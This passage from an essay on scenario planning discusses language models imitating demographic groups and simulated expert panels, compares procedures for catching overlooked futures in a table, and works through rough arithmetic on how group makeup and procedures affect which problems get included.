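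Models can also misrepresent the people they imitate. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. When the models played a member of a group, their answers sometimes resembled what outsiders say about that group more than what its members say about themselves. The answers also varied less than real people's. However, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents, and it reproduced many of the differences in how groups vote. A model may therefore be quite good at describing a typical claimant, but scenario groups often need to hear from an unusual one, such as a claimant who can't read the letter denying her claim.

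Ross and Ross go further and let a model run the whole process. In their German energy study, one model plays five experts. These experts choose 15 drivers with three possible values each, which allows about 14 million combinations, and score how the drivers affect one another. Ross and Ross argue that human panels are small and rarely record dissent, and that dominant members can sway them. They instruct their simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, a record few human workshops leave, so anyone can check how a decision came about.

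But one model plays all five experts. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the formula used earlier for overlapping AI scenarios makes them worth about 1.1 independent experts. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts instead, which might help a little. A simulated panel of stakeholders then weighs aims such as public acceptance against speed and selects the preferred future. This is riskier than using a model to draw up a list, because the group can quickly discard a bad item, whereas a simulated consumer who accepts higher bills makes that concession for real people whom nobody asked.

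### Which procedure suits which omission?

The table compares the procedures on the three ways a group can miss a future. Most entries are inferred from how each procedure works, because few experiments have measured omissions directly.

| Procedure | Nobody in the group knows of it | Somebody knows but doesn't say | The group hears of it and drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Finds only new combinations of known drivers | Helps if members list drivers privately | Keeps more drivers, but striking out pairs can remove futures |
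| Scenario discovery | Finds only what the model can produce | Little help | Helps if the model includes it |
| Premortem | No help | Strong help | Some help |
| Working backwards | May reveal a missing step | Some help | Strong help, if someone picks the right outcome |
| Asking who gains and loses | Can show that a person is missing | Some help | Some help |
| Sincere dissenter | Adds what the dissenter knows | Strong help | Some help |
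| Language model's list | Helps if others have written about it | Some help | Little help |

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how procedures and makeup work together. Without any special procedure, a group of nine engineers and one welfare worker includes wrongly refused claims in its finished scenarios about 6% of the time. Suppose a premortem raises the chance that people mention what they know to 90%, and working backwards raises the share of those points the group keeps from half to 80%. The mixed group would then include the problem 26% of the time. Ten engineers using the same procedures would include it only 7% of the time, because usually none of them knows about it.

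A language model could change this considerably. If its list has a 50% chance of including refused claims, the ten engineers include the problem in their scenarios 43% of the time and the mixed group 53%. But the 43% holds only if engineers keep an item from the model's list as readily as one a colleague has explained to them. If they keep just a quarter of the items found only on the model's list, because nobody in the room can say why they matter, they include the problem about 18% of the time.
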